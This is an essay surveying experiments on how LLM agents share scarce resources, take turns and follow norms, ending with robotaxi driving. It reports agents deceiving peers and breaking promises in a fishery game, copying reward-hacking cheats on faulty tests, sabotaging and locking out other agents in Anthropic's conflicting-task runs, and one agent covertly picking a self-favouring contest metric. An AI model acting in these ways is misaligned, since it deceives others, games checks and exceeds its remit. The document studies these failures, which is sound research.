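Survival alone is also weak evidence of cooperation. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) warns that a prompt with a group target and a fixed number of rounds may suggest an equal split. Agents can then appear cooperative by dividing one number by the other, without responding to what anyone else does. The fishery has a similarly obvious answer of 10 tons each. Agents that always catch that amount would preserve the lake when fishing with copies of themselves, but they might continue to do so while someone else emptied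 it.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) proposes interpreting overuse by comparing what agents take with what a planner would choose for the whole group and with what users would take if each pursued only their own interest. Agents that take more than the planner would choose may simply be selfish. But if they take even more than selfish users would, they are also harming themselves, which selfishness alone can't explain.

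### One agent that won't hold back

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, created agents that were unwilling to limit their catch. They trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports about how people use AI. The documents for one version described users as mostly wanting to help others, while those for the antisocial version described users as mostly wanting to exploit others. They then put these agents in the fishery with copies of the original model.

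| Group | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months |
|---|---|---|
| Five original agents | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |
| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 |
| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 |
| Five prosocial agents | 6 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Five antisocial agents | 0 of 15 | 1.1 |

In the first month, the antisocial agent caught 23.3 tons on average, while each of the others caught 10. That month, it privately planned in every run to mislead the others. When it promised to keep to a limit, it broke the promise with its next catch 82% of the time.

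In one run, one agent caught 30 tons of fish, agreed to a limit of 10, and then planned to take 12 because so small an excess could "be easily explained away". When the others objected, it told them it hadn't meant to exceed the limit. It took 12 tons again the next month, and the lake collapsed in the fourth month. A hint about arithmetic wouldn't have helped, because the agent already knew the limit. Discussion didn't save the lake either, because the agent used it to reassure the others.

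The groups of five prosocial agents did worse than the original model, so a kinder view of people wasn't enough by itself. Kumar and colleagues mention that the extra training sometimes left models unable to answer in the required format, a problem they only partly fixed. The effect of a single prosocial agent is hard to judge because the group it joined was already succeeding.

The antisocial agent was greedy, but it wasn't loyal to a user. When Kumar and colleagues let models choose between tasks, the original model clearly preferred tasks that benefited the user over tasks that benefited someone else, while the antisocial model had almost no such preference. Its behaviour shows how much damage one unrestrained agent can do in a group of five, but not whether loyalty to a user would make an agent act that way.

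In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested something closer to single-minded loyalty. They let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and catches became much less equal. In one run, however, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then gradually accepted the group's limit after talking with the others. This is one of the few experiments to add a selfish agent after a group had settled on a practice, and the practice sometimes survived.

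### Power and relationships

Agents in the standard fishery all have the same power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives agents unequal power in a similar game with four agents and a pool of $120. Each agent can take up to $30 per round, and whatever remains doubles, up to $120. For every $3 an agent takes, it earns $1, but the smaller pool costs each of the four agents 75 cents. The agent therefore gains 25 cents in that round, while the other three lose $2.25 between them.

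In one version, a "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In another, a "king" also chooses last but can take everything that remains. Borah ran each version five times per model.

| Model | Pool survived among equals | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
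| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Most of these models showed restraint among equals but not when one agent had more power. GPT-4o was the exception, but its king may not have held back out of consideration. In the run that Borah describes in detail, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one, as a patient selfish agent would.

The structure of a game can also affect restraint among equals. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in Curvo and colleagues' game in the first month but preserved the pool in Borah's game in all five runs. This may be because money left in the pool pays every agent immediately, whereas fish left in the lake bring the agents no reward until someone catches them.

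Telling agents about their relationships with each other can also change their behaviour. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) expanded the agents' instructions for the fishery to describe how favourably two agents regarded each other, how far they trusted each other's statements, or how they responded to each other's proposals. In groups of three, entirely positive relationships gave clearly better results than entirely negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons.

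However, describing the other agents positively didn't reliably work better than not describing them at all. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 did about as well in groups of five with or without a positive description, while Llama 3.3 often did better with one and two other models sometimes did worse. Developers might therefore weaken restraint if they describe other people's agents as rivals, but calling those agents friends might not strengthen it.

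Groups of agents can also elect a leader. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added candidates whose social value orientations ranged from competitive to altruistic. Agents voted on the candidates' policies each round but still chose their own catches. Elected leadership more than doubled survival time, and agents most often elected candidates who wanted the group to do well. The later section on remedies covers binding sanctions.

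### Putting oneself or the group first

Most agents in these experiments are copies of one model with the same instructions, and none has a real user who benefits from its catch. The copies may cooperate because they reason alike, which wouldn't help two people whose agents come from different companies or have different instructions.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing loyalty. Its motivating example is a group of AI assistants that work for different users and share an online service with limited capacity. Each assistant can send requests aggressively for its own user or hold back. If too many are aggressive, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants don't know each other and can't negotiate, and their users don't have time to approve each request.

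The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three simpler games. Half the instructions told the model to be selfish, or used a similar word such as "self-interested", and the other half told it to be collective or altruistic. Each model described its strategy in words and then turned it into a program. The programs played in groups of 4 to 256 for 20 rounds, and their only information was how many players had cooperated in earlier rounds.

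In one of the games, each player starts a round with 1 unit and can keep it or contribute it. Contributions double, and everyone shares the result equally. Each player ends up with 2 units if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. A single player who keeps their unit while everyone else contributes gets 2.5 in a group of four and 2.97 in a group of 64. A free rider therefore gains more in a larger group, because a player's own contribution has less effect on what they get back.

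Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could change their assistants. After several games, each user compared results with another user chosen at random. The more the other user had earned, the more likely the first was to copy that user's model and choice of selfish or collective instructions. In larger groups, selfish instructions came to dominate and everyone did poorly.

This supports what Gabriel and colleagues argue about competition between assistants. Even if every assistant starts with considerate instructions, users may drop those instructions after seeing that someone else's pushier assistant does better.

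But the simulated users cared only about their own earnings. Real users differ, and the delegation experiments gave mixed evidence about how selfish people want their agents to be. An instruction to be selfish is also cruder than loyalty, since a user can want an assistant to put them first without ignoring everyone else. The games had no courtesy norm for the assistants to weaken, and the three models were small and inexpensive.

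In Rehm's experiment, agents voted on a law that would remove one member so that the lake could feed the rest. Agents' approval of their own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91%, depending on a single sentence added to the prompt, such as an appeal to the agent's duty to the community or to its own interests. A model's willingness to make sacrifices may therefore depend heavily on what its developer or user tells it.

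### How cheating spreads between agents

Bicchieri's account predicts that people stop following a norm when they see others breaking it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (November 2026) tested whether AI agents do the same. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how someone grades the work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models, and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

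Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions prohibited bypassing tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

Agents in a team could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. The system automatically marked code that passed the tests as accepted and all other code as rejected. Most agents ran the model GPT-5.6 Luna, which gave these results in separate experiments:

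| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat that an audit had later reversed | 68% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

In the first round, 33% of team members cheated even though the file was still empty, so they had no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of the 68 agents who worked alone and read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 team members who had an empty file and no such sentence.

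That sentence gave agents no method for cheating, so it probably worked as permission. But an example also shows agents how to cheat. When agents working alone saw a working cheat with no name or label attached, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. Agents also cheated more after seeing honest code fail, with 14% cheating when six teammates' honest code had failed, compared with none when the file was empty.

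Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others were always honest. Where the honest agents said nothing, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

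Cheating spread less readily to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap shrank to 39% compared with 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Agents seemed to pass on a trick for one task more than a lasting willingness to break rules.

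Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early enough. When the file showed one teammate's unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated if they saw no warning, 12 if they saw one and 2 if they saw two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking may depend on the setting, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

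Cheating on a test breaks a written rule, and a teammate who does it doesn't take anyone's place. The agents also worked on shared tasks and had no separate users. Still, a booking site could have a similar effect if it accepted five simultaneous reservations from one customer, because other agents that learned of this would know that the trick works and that the site allows it.

### Minorities that overturn conventions

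Researchers who study how a small group can change what everyone else does often use a naming game. Agents meet in random pairs, and each picks a word from a list, trying to match the other. Each agent remembers only its recent meetings. After many meetings, the population usually settles on one word. The researchers then add committed agents that always use a different word, and increase their number until the others switch.

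In one experiment, people switched to a new word when about 25% of the group was committed to it. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found no single threshold for LLM agents. The study ran simulations with four fairly small open models and used a mathematical model to extend the results to large populations. In one population of DeepSeek agents, a committed group of 3% was enough to replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. Another pair of words needed 21% in one direction and 29% in the other. Some changes happened without any committed agents, and others were impossible with any number of them.

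Flint and colleagues found that a minority too small to make a change directly can occasionally make it in two steps, by first moving the population to a third word. However, under 10% of the two-step routes needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct change did.

The uneven thresholds fit Gabriel and colleagues' warning that cooperation may be easier to lose than to restore. But the game tests a convention rather than a courtesy norm, because agents give nothing up by choosing one word over another. Agents that stop waiting their turn may gain from it, which gives others a further reason to follow them. Ending a courtesy might therefore take a smaller minority than these experiments suggest, though none of them tested this.

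Agents may also agree on a name without influencing each other much. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested 12 open models and found that conventions formed largely because copies of a model already favoured the same names. When each agent saw the list of names in a different order, seven of eight models still reached agreement but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer reached it reliably.

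Bin Tareaf also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two choices lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

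## Language-model agents in queues, turn-taking games and conflicting tasks

A group of agents can preserve a fishery by all doing the same thing, such as each catching 10 tons a month. Taking turns requires them to do different things, which is awkward for two copies of one model with the same instructions, because any reason one has to go first applies equally to the other.

### Learning to alternate

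Researchers often study turn-taking with a game called the Battle of the Sexes. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one would rather watch football and the other would rather go to the ballet. Each benefits most when they go together to the event they prefer, less when they go together to the other event, and not at all when they go alone. People who play this game repeatedly tend to alternate between the two events.

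In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played ten rounds against a simple program that alternated between two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option, so their choices differed every other round. GPT-4 scored nothing in those rounds, although matching the program's choice would have earned it some points.

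When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards, and when it watched the same game as an outsider, it was right from round 3. But it didn't use these predictions when choosing its own moves. Once the researchers had it make a prediction before each choice, it began alternating in round 6.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a player that had defected once. When Akata and colleagues told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in round 3. Turn-taking also needs some tolerance for mistakes, or a single missed turn could end the arrangement. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

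Later models varied widely. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents chose the same option almost every time by the end of a repeated Battle of the Sexes, while pairs of Llama 3.1 405B agents still mostly chose different options. These scores don't measure turn-taking, because a pair that always chose one agent's preferred option would also coordinate perfectly. Letting agents talk didn't always help them coordinate. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), Llama 4 agents often did slightly better without messages when they played in English or Arabic.

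### Who gets the better deal

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents buy from a shared supply of resources such as wood, stone and gold. Each has three private projects that earn points and need particular mixtures of resources. The agents can send each other up to five messages, then place their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any resource, neither earns anything that round. Each agent is told to maximise its own total over four rounds.

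This comes fairly close to two assistants with different users, because each agent has goals that the other can't see. In the most competitive games, the best joint result was only about half of what the agents would have earned if both had got everything they wanted. The researchers designed the games so that the best joint result could favour either agent, so taking turns at the better deal would have been a natural solution.

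The agents seldom took turns getting the higher payoff. In games where the projects stayed the same, the agent with the higher payoff changed from one round to the next only 16.3% of the time, and it changed every round in just 2.2% of games. If a coin toss had decided who came out ahead in each round, these figures would have been 50% and 12.5%.

Two features of the games may have lowered those figures. In a third of the games, both agents could get everything they wanted in the same round, so neither had to give way. Even if no switching happened in those games, the rates in the others would be only about 24% and 3.3%. The figures also appear to include games in which one agent's memory was wiped after every round, which makes it hard for that agent to remember whose turn it is.

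One reason the agents didn't alternate is that they often repeated an order that had worked. After a round in which they stayed within the supply, they placed exactly the same orders about half the time, which kept the same agents ahead. The agents asked for equal amounts of a resource in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds fell short of the best joint result. Equal division works well enough for a resource that can be split, such as fish, but not for a restaurant table that only one party can use.

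Agents avoided clashes much better when they could talk. In the most competitive games, agents that could talk earned 63% of the best joint total, compared with 18% for agents that couldn't. However, an AI judge, which the researchers checked against human ratings, found that an agent had broken a public commitment in 17.1% of all rounds and in 41.7% of the rounds where orders exceeded supply.

Some of these agents seem to have lost track of the agreement. An agent would propose a division, hear the other accept, and then work out its order from scratch in its private notes without mentioning its proposal. Others went back to the order that was most profitable for themselves once they noticed it. When Yao and colleagues showed one pair of models each other's projects in advance, the models broke commitments almost as often as they had without that information (13.8% of rounds, compared with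 14.8%). An offer such as "Sushi tonight, if you choose next time" is of little use from an agent that won't keep its promise, whether because it has forgotten or because it has changed its mind.

### Alternating in step

Agents can also alternate without taking turns. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small open models play four kinds of game for ten rounds. One of them was a version of chicken with these payoffs:

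| | B pushes ahead | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A pushes ahead** | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |
| **A yields** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Two of the four models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, changed their choice almost every round when they couldn't send messages. Both agents switched every round in 583 of 600 Qwen pairs and 526 of 599 Granite pairs. But in 88.2% of those Qwen pairs and 79.7% of the Granite pairs, both agents yielded in one round and both pushed ahead in the next.

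Under the payoffs above, agents that take turns average 3 points a round, while agents that both yield in one round and both refuse to yield in the next average 1.5. Each agent yields 50% of the time in both cases, so a researcher who counted only how often each one yielded might conclude that the agents were sharing fairly in both.

The switching probably had little to do with courtesy. The same two models also alternated in a game where one option was better whatever the other player did. Lorè and colleagues point out that a tendency not to repeat the last answer would produce this pattern, although they didn't test that explanation. Two agents with this tendency take turns only if they start with different choices, and copies of one model are likely to start with the same choice.

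In another treatment, each agent could send one non-binding sentence before every round. Across all four models and all four games, agents then changed their choice 18.9% of the time instead of 63.8%, and more pairs settled into steady mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation works well in this version of chicken because two agents that always yield earn 3 points each, as much as they would by taking turns. But being steadier and more generous isn't enough where exactly one agent has to go, as at a one-lane bridge.

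### Looking beyond the next move

Agents can really alternate if they consider how the other's strategy will unfold. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) compared three ways of using the model Qwen 3.5-27B. The first asked it directly for its next action. The second had it predict the other player's next move before each choice, a method that had worked for GPT-4. The third had it guess the other player's strategy, then simulated how the game would continue and chose the action with the best results over time.

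In one of the games, two sellers can each charge the regular price, run a promotion or start a price war, and the cooperative pattern is to take turns running promotions. In rounds 190 to 200, agents using the third method followed this pattern perfectly in all 20 runs. Agents using either of the other methods never followed it.

The best immediate reply to a promotion here is another promotion, so an agent that looks only one move ahead will never let its rival promote alone, even if it predicts the rival's move correctly. In the Battle of the Sexes, by contrast, going along with the other player's turn benefits a player immediately, so GPT-4 needed only a correct prediction. The driving games with and without automatic steering differ in the same way.

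However, Kang's prompt described the rota and told each agent to expect the other to follow it. The experiment is therefore more like sending two assistants to a place where turn-taking is already the custom than leaving them to work out a custom of their own. This is encouraging for courtesy norms, which usually exist before the agents arrive, but each agent still needed a reason to believe the other would comply.

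Kang also proves that, under certain assumptions, agents that learn each other's strategies and respond well to them end up close to a Nash equilibrium. Their behaviour would then be stable, but they might not take turns, because mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma can also be an equilibrium.

Telling an agent to think about the other side may not help. When Yao and colleagues added such an instruction for one pair of models in the most competitive games, the share of rounds with the best joint result fell from 20.7% to 16.3%. They suggest that the extra deliberation distracted the agents from carrying out their plans. With only 20 games, the drop could also be due to chance.

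### More requests than places

Queues and crowded services involve the same problem with more parties. Mori and Johnson (2026) studied it in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, using the El Farol Bar problem, in which people decide independently whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if it isn't too full. In each round, every agent either asks for a place or holds back. If too many ask, the system overloads. The agents know how many agents and places there are, and they can see how many agents asked in recent rounds, but they can't communicate.

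Mori and Johnson compared the models with agents that ask at random, at a rate that makes the average number of requests equal the number of places. Suppose three agents share one place and each asks with probability 1/3. The chance that nobody asks is (2/3)³, or 8/27. The chance that exactly one asks is 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)², or 12/27. In the remaining 7/27 of rounds, or 25.9%, two or three agents ask and the system overloads.

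The main comparison used four agents and two places, so each random agent asks half the time and the 16 possible combinations of choices are equally likely. Exactly three agents ask in four of these combinations and all four ask in one, so the overload rate is 5/16.

| Four agents, two places | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Random requests that match capacity on average | 31.3% |
| Smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku) | 53.8% |
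| Larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 72.5% |

Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents can make a shared system less safe. But each agent was trying to maximise its own score, not to prevent overload. An agent gained a point for asking for a place when there was room, or for holding back when the system overloaded. Otherwise it lost a point, even if it had held back and left the places to others.

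These rules give agents little reason to be considerate. If two of the other three agents are asking, the fourth loses a point whatever it does, but asking also spoils the round for the two that would have got in. Selfish agents choosing at random would settle at asking about 65% of the time, where asking and holding back score equally well on average. They would then overload the system in 57% of rounds. The smaller models did about as badly, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

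With three agents and one place, the scoring doesn't reward turn-taking. A perfect rotation gives one agent a point and takes a point from each of the other two. If two agents ask at once, the one that held back gains a point and the other two each lose one, so the group's total is the same.

The gap between larger and smaller models is also uncertain. The groups were tiny, most of the models are old, and the runs differed in the personalities the prompts gave the agents and the amount of randomness the researchers added. The 72.5% overload rate is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results. An overload requires requests from at least three of the four agents, so at that rate the average agent would contribute to one in at least 54% of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson put 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with large models into a category whose members contributed to overload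 in only 21% of rounds on average.

Prompt wording had a large effect. In groups of three larger models competing for one place, agents told to be cautious and avoid crowds overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, almost exactly the random rate. The overload rate was 81% for agents told to expect recent patterns to continue and 89% for those told to be optimistic.

Caution could disadvantage the agent's own user, though. Mori and Johnson grouped all 154 agents in their experiments by behaviour. The most hesitant group asked for a place in only 20% of rounds, and their longest wait between successful requests averaged 73.5 rounds. Three never got a place in 100 rounds. Someone who lets others go first in a real queue still moves forward, but these agents gained no priority by waiting.

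### Scarce and plentiful places

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) varied the number of places for seven agents from one to six. Groups of different models that adapted to their results overloaded the system more than random choice would when there were places for fewer than about half the agents, and less when there were places for more. For example, Johnson recommends giving seven electric cars the same cheap software if they share two charging stations, and a mixture of models that learn if they share five.

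The recommendation for two stations goes further than the experiment supports. The "identical" group that did best under scarcity contained no real models. Johnson calculated its results from seven independent coin tosses, each weighted to match the number of places. Seven copies of a real model might all make the same choice.

The other groups used very small language models from several years ago, which only predicted the next number in a list of past demand. Separate code turned each prediction into the chance that an agent would ask for a place. Unusually, agents also counted as winning when they held back during an overload. With only one place available, some agents won 84% of the time although the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. They can't have got the place in more than 8.5% of rounds, so most of their wins came from holding back.

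### Similar agents acting at once

When agents reason alike from the same information, they can all make the same choice at the same moment. If each one notices that a restaurant was quiet last Tuesday and concludes that this Tuesday is a good time to go, the restaurant will be full. Mori and Johnson show how quickly this adds up. If N agents each ask with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ, the number of requests has the variance

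N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If 100 agents each ask half the time for one of 50 places, and they choose independently, the number of requests typically differs from 50 by about 5. With a correlation of 0.1 between their choices, it typically differs by more than 16. The average is still 50, but the agents leave many places empty in some rounds and request many more than exist in others.

Mori and Johnson explain their results this way, but their measurements give the explanation little support. In the groups of three with a shared personality, the correlations between agents' choices were close to zero. The agents may simply have asked too often. Three agents that each independently ask 80% of the time will overload a single place in 90% of rounds.

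Anthropic has more direct evidence that copies of a model make similar choices. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name. In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs chose the same title for their first story, although nobody suggested a subject. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on one strategy and then all defected at the same time, which reduced their total payoff.

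Anthropic also asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times per second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Competition for slots can also cause such a flood, even among quite different agents. Suppose a system gives each free slot to whichever agent asks next. An agent that asks twice as often as the others gets about twice as many slots as each of them. Once every agent does the same, each is back to its original share and the system has to handle twice as many requests. People compete in the same way when they keep refreshing a ticket website. Similar agents may reach this point faster because they all think of the same tactic at once.

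Anthropic describes the job queue only briefly and doesn't report how people would have behaved in the same position. The agents also had no numbered tickets or visible line, which people normally rely on to queue. The run therefore shows agents failing to invent a queue rather than pushing into an existing one.

Anthropic expects agents to vary more in ordinary use than in its tests, because they will run on different models and know different things about their users. The negotiation study offers some evidence that variety helps. In the most competitive games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8% of the best joint total, compared with 63.7% for two Sonnet agents and 68.2% for two GPT-5 mini agents. The mixed pair also exceeded the supply less than half as often as either matched pair. When the agents' goals were more compatible, variety mattered less and a weaker model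 could hold back a stronger partner.

If this holds more widely, the number of popular assistants could affect how often their users compete for the same thing. Even if none of the assistants is selfish, a thousand diners whose assistants all run on one model might try the same restaurant at the same minute, then the same second choice if it is full.

### Incompatible instructions

In the experiments above, an agent that lost one round could try again in the next. Anthropic also tested what agents do when only one of them can succeed. It gave three copies of a model access to the same program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, none of the agents knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model, each lasting up to four hours.

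The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, whereas a person whose colleague kept undoing their work would normally ask what was going on. The agents began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own. They locked each other out, shut down each other's programs and disguised what they were doing. Anthropic says it based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use.

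Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. In some episodes, one agent won by force, usually by removing the others' access. In others, all but one agent gave up, which Anthropic calls passivity. Some ended in a truce, where all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict, and the rest never reached a settlement. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

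The 98% figure describes how the conflicts ended, and some were hostile before then. In several runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then restored the others' access and made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't simply more considerate, since they can also take forceful action faster. One Mythos Preview agent considered locking the others out, while noting that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It saw the alternative as an endless fight that would leave the program unusable for everyone.

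Agents that reached a truce had usually realised that the others were following different orders and weren't hostile. Many then apologised in notes to each other, removed the harmful code they had written and asked for a person to step in. Considerate colleagues would behave in much the same way, but probably wouldn't have sabotaged each other first.

This experiment comes closer to testing loyalty than the capacity game did, because each agent had its own instructions and could carry them out only at the others' expense. The agents also overwrote each other's work, breaking a norm among people who share a workplace, though some later followed it again. However, every agent in an episode was a copy of the same model, so we can't tell from the results how Mythos 5 would fare against a different model that keeps fighting. That gap matters because a single unrestrained agent was enough to ruin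 a group in the fishery.

The agents also had no real users who could say afterwards how well they had been served. A simulated market in which each agent has its own customer, such as Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, would be a more natural place to measure that. A test of courtesy would need customers who want the same scarce thing, so that one agent's restraint leaves something for another agent's customer.

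### What a truce costs the user

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents settled their conflict with a contest. Each would build its version of the program, and the fastest version would stay. The Go and TypeScript agents lost to the Rust agent, accepted the result and handed over the code, giving up on what their users had asked for.

An agent can do this and still be loyal to its user. If the three agents had kept fighting, probably none of their users would have got a working program. A fair contest gives each user a one-in-three chance, so an agent that cares only about its own user can still have good reason to enter. It also has to accept defeat, because the others won't agree to a contest if they expect the losers to start fighting again. Gabriel and colleagues hope that this kind of commitment will let assistants reach agreements that people can't.

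The agents may have had no right to stake their users' choice of programming language. A user who asked for Go may have colleagues who know only Go, in which case a faster program in Rust is useless to them. A human contractor would probably phone the client before agreeing. Most people would forgive an assistant for losing a restaurant table on a coin toss, but few would want it to risk their hospital appointment that way.

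The contest may not have been fair either. The Rust agent privately expected to win a test of speed and described the proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would favour Rust but seem neutral to the others, and reminded itself not to look as if it was picking a convenient one. An agent can therefore appear courteous while remaining loyal to its user, by proposing a procedure it expects to win. The other agents would have needed to question the measure before agreeing to it, and their users weren't there to do so.

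## Driverless cars and routing apps on public roads

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, now operate on streets where people already have habits about who goes first. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. A robotaxi isn't fully a user-loyal agent, because the passenger chooses only the destination and the company decides how the car drives. But its passenger wants to arrive soon, and the car regularly encounters people who want to go first.

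### How assertively robotaxis drive

For years, Waymo's cars were known for giving way. If one reached a stop sign at the same time as another car, it waited. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that the company then changed its approach. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said that Waymo needed this to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic, and that overly passive cars become disruptive.

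Bindley describes a Waymo at a four-way stop that avoided waiting its turn by setting off together with the car beside it. Another Waymo began accelerating at a crosswalk as soon as a pedestrian had passed in front of it. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) recounts a similar rolling start, which the San Francisco Chronicle had reported after a ride-along with William Riggs, an engineering professor. These are single encounters, and neither article includes a count of how often the cars yielded before and after the change.

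David Margines, another product director at Waymo, argues that the change is considerate because an assertive car does what other people on the road expect, which makes it more predictable. He also says the cars became safer, according to Waymo's data, which SFist had not seen.

Research on human drivers gives the argument some support. In *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*, Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023) studied left turns across oncoming traffic and found that drivers sometimes coordinate by acting competitively, since keeping up speed makes it clear who is going first. They also describe cases where a driver with priority offers to let a turning car through, but the turning car doesn't recognise the offer and both wait longer. A car can therefore cooperate poorly by failing to accept a courtesy as well as by failing to show one.

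Passengers benefit too. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, told Bindley that she used to avoid them for trips downtown because they weren't agile enough, but now takes them there. If many customers feel the same, robotaxi companies have a commercial reason to make their cars pushier. Gabriel and colleagues expect a similar commercial pressure on competing assistants.

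### Waiting at a crosswalk

Even before those reports of more assertive driving, Waymos did not always stop for pedestrians. In the best-known field test, in late 2024, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler repeatedly stepped into a marked crosswalk in San Francisco to see whether approaching Waymos would stop. They did so about three times in ten over more than 20 attempts, according to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*

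Twenty attempts at one crosswalk are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If exactly six of the 20 cars had stopped, the true rate there could plausibly be between 12% and 54%. Slashdot gives no comparable count for human drivers, who often fail to stop as well. Fowler points out that California law requires drivers to stop, so stopping is more a legal duty than a courtesy.

Waymo said that its software looks for signs that a pedestrian really means to cross, and that a car might not stop if the cars next to it don't yield. This can be safer, since a pedestrian who walks out in front of a stopped car may be hit by one in the next lane. But it also means that a Waymo yields partly on condition that others do, like the people in Bicchieri's account. A fleet with this policy would tend to copy the local habit, whether good or bad.

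Phil Koopman, who researches autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested that Waymos should come to a conspicuous stop instead, because other drivers might follow their example. We can't tell from Fowler's test whether they would.

When a driverless car yields to every pedestrian, this is courteous to them but can delay the drivers behind the car. One commenter on Slashdot described a Waymo that waited at a stop sign for about five minutes while a crowd crossed to a parking garage, with several cars stuck behind it. Other commenters replied that the crowd had every right to cross, though the drivers were delayed either way.

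### School buses and police signals

Waymo's school-bus recall also resulted from consideration for the wrong party. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, so that children can cross. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains why some of its cars drove on too early.

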